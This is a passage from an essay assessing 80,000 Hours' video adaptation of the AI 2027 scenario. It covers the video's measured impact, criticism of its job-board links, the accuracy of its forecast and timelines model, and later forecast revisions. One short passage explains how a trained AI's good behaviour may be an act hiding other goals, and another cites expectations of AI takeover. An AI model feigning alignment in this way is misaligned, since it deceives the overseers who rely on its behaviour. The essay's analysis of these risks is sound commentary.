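Messinger writes that the team lacks "good data on who's watching or whether it changes behavior". The team wants viewers to act on what they have learned but isn't sure how. In January 2026, a reader asked what 80,000 Hours was evaluating the videos for. Messinger replied that the team still had no final measure of success and did not know how much impact it was having. She called this its biggest open question and hoped to have an answer within a quarter or two.

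The evidence of the video's influence so far is anecdotal. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, gave good feedback. Two people at Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers, said it was the one thing they would recommend to a friend. Their praise suggests that people in the field think the video represents their concerns well, but it is little evidence of how the video affected its millions of other viewers.

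80,000 Hours has good reason not to treat attention as success. Over two and a half years, it spent $4.8 million on social media ads and sponsoring YouTubers, and the results generally met or beat its expectations. But a 2025 analysis found that the ads weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as 80,000 Hours wanted, so it cut back. The video was cheaper per hour than the ads, but its audience is less targeted.

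80,000 Hours' other statistics don't show what effect the video had. In its update for the second half of 2025, it reported about 181 newly discovered job placements through its job board, without linking any of them to the video. It also said that the board was sending employers more weak candidates than in 2024. A mass audience could have that effect, but 80,000 Hours doesn't attribute the change to the video. Visits to its website fell in 2025, mainly because it had reduced its marketing. If 1% of the video's views had led to a visit, the extra 89,000 visits would be hard to notice next to the site's 6.6 million in 2024.

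A survey of viewers could provide better evidence of the video's effect. The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about existential risks, surveys people who have seen a piece of media to find out how many changed their minds about whether AI threatens human existence. Its founder, Otto, reports an average lasting change of 22% and suggested using the method for YouTube videos. This would show whether the video persuades people, but not whether they then change careers.

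Opinion polls from 2026 show wide public concern about AI, but they can't show whether the video contributed to it. For that, pollsters would need to ask who had seen the video and compare viewers with similar people who hadn't. Many other things could also have contributed. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a researcher resigned over the risk of extinction, and that his post about it drew more than 100 million views.

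### Where the video sent people

Despite the lack of data, people argued about whether the video might do harm. In its first week, one critic followed the links to careers and then to the 80,000 Hours job board. Three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies whose race Floyd warns about in the video. The critic also found an article on whether to work at such companies, but it was much less prominent. He reasoned that if 1% of viewers considered changing careers, a figure he assumed, tens of thousands of people would take this path.

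He objected that safety staff at these companies often end up helping to release products, and that having well-meaning people there makes the companies look more trustworthy than they are. He noted that Kokotajlo was one of many who had left OpenAI over such concerns. He wanted 80,000 Hours to keep company jobs off the top of the list in launch week, label them as high-risk, and perhaps make people answer a few questions first, as some brokers do before selling risky investments. He didn't ask it to remove all of them.

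Another critic thought 80,000 Hours shouldn't advertise any jobs at companies trying to build superintelligence. In his view nobody has shown that such a system can be kept aligned, so safety work there gives false reassurance. Others answered that if the companies are going to build it anyway, it's better to have people there who worry about the risks.

80,000 Hours replied that it doesn't list jobs that advance capabilities at the leading AI companies, and that it tries to choose safety roles with real influence. It admitted it could make mistakes and asked people to report jobs that were about safety in name only. It also said it would not list a harmful job even if a conscientious person might do less damage in it than someone else.

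This answers the charge that 80,000 Hours knowingly recruits for dangerous work, but not the narrower complaint about what newcomers saw first. For its third video, in 2026, 80,000 Hours built a new landing page that sorts people by whether they need more background, more skills or a list of openings. It admitted that it could have made the next steps clearer before then.

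## Does the video give a fair account of the forecast?

Apart from his cuts to the endings, Floyd retells the scenario's plot fairly, but he makes the forecast sound better supported than it was. One online critic argues this in detail and lists three caveats the video omits. First, the forecast depends on its authors' guesses, so people who neither share nor trust those guesses have little reason to believe it. Second, the authors' choices in building their timelines model largely determine its dates, whatever data they put in. Third, the forecast relies on METR's graph of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, and several researchers think the graph can't support predictions.

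Viewers get some idea of how much of the forecast is guesswork. Floyd calls the race ending the authors' best guess, and one of them says on camera that they kept asking what would most plausibly happen next. But earlier Floyd describes AI 2027 as "thoroughly researched", and he never mentions the model or METR's graph.

Floyd does say that the exact story is "very unlikely" to come true. That is honest, but it would be true of any story this detailed. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but a detailed scenario gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if a particular one is unlikely. Viewers needed to know how likely the broad course of events is, such as AI taking over AI research within two years, but Floyd gives no odds for that.

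The critic also objects to how Floyd sums up expert opinion. When Floyd says that none of "these experts" doubts a wild future is coming, he strictly means the few people in his clips, but viewers could easily hear a claim about the whole field. In a 2025 survey by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, 76% of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely to scale up to AGI, which is almost the opposite of what Floyd tells viewers. In a late-2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, researchers' median dates for AGI were 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's.

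The best reply is that such surveys have been unreliable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026. The surveys are therefore weak evidence against AI 2027, but nobody watching in July 2025 could have known that. Floyd should have told viewers that most of the researchers surveyed disagreed with him.

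### The model behind the dates

A computational physicist went through the code of the timelines model published with the scenario. The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In one version, each doubling of the length of task that AI can handle takes 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then infinitely many doublings take

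4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four years, however weak AI is at the start. When someone changed the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a most likely date of mid-2026. The physicist found little evidence for the 10% figure, and the model did not account for the possibility that the figure was wrong.

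Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. He disagreed with much of its reasoning but accepted some points and changed the write-up. In July 2025 he moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. The AI Futures Project replaced the model that December. The new model also predicted from METR's task lengths at first. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project concedes that this method has "huge weaknesses" and adds two others.

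None of this makes Floyd's retelling wrong, since he doesn't use the model, but it does count against "thoroughly researched".

### A story in place of an argument

Matt Reardon's main objection, as Messinger summarises it, was that the video doesn't make an argument. He thought the MechaHitler video did better. A commenter on the launch announcement worried that listeners have to trust the teller of a specific story, whereas someone presenting an abstract model can state its assumptions and the alternatives so that listeners can check the reasoning. The makers had said that a story needs less trust than an argument. Both sides may be right, because a story needs less trust to hold people's attention but probably more to change their minds.

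"No argument" is a little too strong, because Floyd and his interviewees explain why misalignment might happen. Developers can't specify exactly what an AI should want, so they train it on how it behaves, and good behaviour may be an act. One interviewee compares this to job applicants who sound keen to work somewhere but may just want the pay.

The video explains much less about why automated research would produce superintelligence within months. Floyd's Covid example shows why people underestimate accelerating growth, but it gives no reason to expect AI progress to accelerate for long.

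The team's fullest reply is its third video, from March 2026, which goes through the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to 80,000 Hours, Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours. He also spoke to a sitting congressman, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hold a range of views on the book. He discusses where the team disagrees with it.

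The team's third video still tells a story, adapted from a fictional scenario in the book. One viewer couldn't tell why the AI in the story acts as it does, and another thought the video might be too technical for a general audience. The third video also can't help people who watched only the first.

### Alarm, China and language models

Messinger lists four complaints from YouTube commenters: fear-mongering, too much speculation, the US–China framing, and too much faith in language models, which some call mere "prediction tools".

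Others reacted similarly. In *Disbelieving AI 2027*, a response to the video, the hosts of the podcast Increments call the video a "bleak portrayal" and present their episode as a push against AGI hype. *Superintelligence?*, a critique on a University of Texas website, calls the video and the scenario's mission "wildly speculative" and "a tad bit dramatic". Someone who showed the video to acquaintances reports that they dismissed the channel as more hype and doom. Another viewer came away feeling that nothing could be done. But a viewer who had avoided AI 2027 to protect their mental health found the video approachable, partly because of Floyd's manner.

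The charge of alarmism is fair only if the danger is exaggerated, and the video does little to help viewers judge whether it is. Its tone is milder than the scenario's, though, because Floyd leaves out the biological weapons.

Floyd anticipated the complaint about China. Just before the committee votes, he says the race "isn't about any one country being evil" but about how competition works when the stakes are high. He would have been more convincing if he had kept China's offer to pause in the video. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the rivalry comes from the companies, where people talk about building superintelligence before China and then beating China. He thinks the scenario depicts what that might look like.

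Later results have weakened the complaint about language models. Developers do train these models to predict the next word, but that hasn't severely limited what they can do. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI reached 94% by September.

Marcus makes a better case for doubt in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He thinks the scenario ignores AI's long history of broken promises, such as the 2012 promise that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017 and the 2023 promise that language models would stop making things up within months. He seriously doubted that agents that still stumbled in mid-2025 could become "great" by the end of that year.

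### Why the title says 2027

Many people took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI in 2027. But 2027 was only their mode, or most likely year, and their medians were later. An invented forecast shows how the two can differ:

| Year AGI arrives | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 20% | 55% |
| 2029 | 15% | 70% |
| After 2029, spread over many years | 30% | n/a |

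The mode is 2027, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. But the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2028, so that is the median. A forecaster with these beliefs would still bet against AGI arriving by the end of 2027.

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began drafting in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Floyd doesn't explain any of this in the video.

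A subtler problem is that a writer who builds a scenario one step at a time, always picking the most plausible next event, can end up with a story that moves too fast. Suppose that each of two steps has a 40% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 30% chance of taking nine. Three months is the most likely length for each step, but the chance that both take three months is only 16%. The most likely total is 12 months, with a 33% chance, because several combinations add up to it. A reader pointed this out after one of the authors said the scenario was close to most of their modes, or most likely dates, which were around 2027 or 2028.

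### Later, then much sooner

The authors' medians for AGI, meaning here an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, first moved later and then came back:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

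The video got most of its views in 2025, while the forecasters were moving their dates later than those in the story. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, they complain that the *Guardian* and others compared the mode (the most likely year) of the old forecast with other statistics from the new ones. This made the delay look longer than it was.

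By April, coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches that milestone when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The August update changed the dates only slightly and clarified that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

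The big change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

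All of the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such AI researchers would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. For the most confident of them, AGI by the end of 2027 is therefore more likely than not, which Kokotajlo didn't believe when he published AI 2027.

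Others were changing their minds too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. But many people were sceptical. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings before having second thoughts. He points out that the findings cover only the automation of AI research. Surpassing experts in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect, and METR's report has no evidence on that. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

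Kokotajlo discussed the same question with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, on 27 November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, traces their main disagreement to whether AI could keep speeding up AI research with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and puts the chance of superintelligence before 2029 at over 50%. Erdil puts it at around 20%, and his median for full automation is 2040. They agree that society needs a plan in either case, and that the US should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

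The exchange lends some support to Floyd's line about the wild future. Children who were in kindergarten when he filmed will finish college in about 2042, and even Erdil's median comes slightly before then. But Erdil is only one sceptic, so this doesn't show that Floyd is right about experts in general.

### What has happened since

*AI 2027* has done well so far as a forecast of AI, and less well on politics and the economy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, events that take ten months in the scenario take about 15 in reality. By August they had raised their estimate to 70–90%. They were grading their own forecast, but Todd also counts it among the most accurate. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his revenue comparison is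 striking. The largest AI company in the scenario earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

Floyd's description of agents as keen but unreliable interns fits the general-purpose agents of 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent the month the video came out and advertised it with a travel booking, but it struggled to find users. Coding agents did much better. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025 and over $2.5 billion by February 2026.

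Marcus had a point about the pace in 2025. In the scenario, AI scores 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while the best actual score was 74.5%. But coding agents improved so much over the following months that the AI Futures Project called the scenario's account of early 2026 "very on-point".

Floyd also says that AI speeds up OpenBrain's research by 50% in 2026. For much of that year, the authors thought the real speed-up was well behind the scenario, but their November estimate of 1.7 times put it five months ahead. The gap between that estimate and the scenario's 50% is larger than it looks, because the 50% applies only to better methods. These account for about half of progress, so progress as a whole is only about 25% faster in the scenario. However, the November estimate relies heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, and Lifland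 and colleagues warn that their rushed analysis may contain errors.

The scenario's prediction about China hasn't come true. Floyd says that in the story China "fully wakes up" in early to mid-2026 and starts nationalising AI research. In August the AI Futures Project called this part of the scenario "more of a miss" because it had seen no sign of the government merging the country's AI projects.

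The economic shockwave that Floyd describes after the release of Agent-1-mini has not happened. Todd found no large effect on employment or GDP by October 2026. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that most people would still be doing their jobs much as before when superintelligence arrived, because he expects AI companies to automate their own research before other work. If he is right, we can't infer much from a calm job market about how close superintelligence is. But viewers of the video would expect mass layoffs and protests first.
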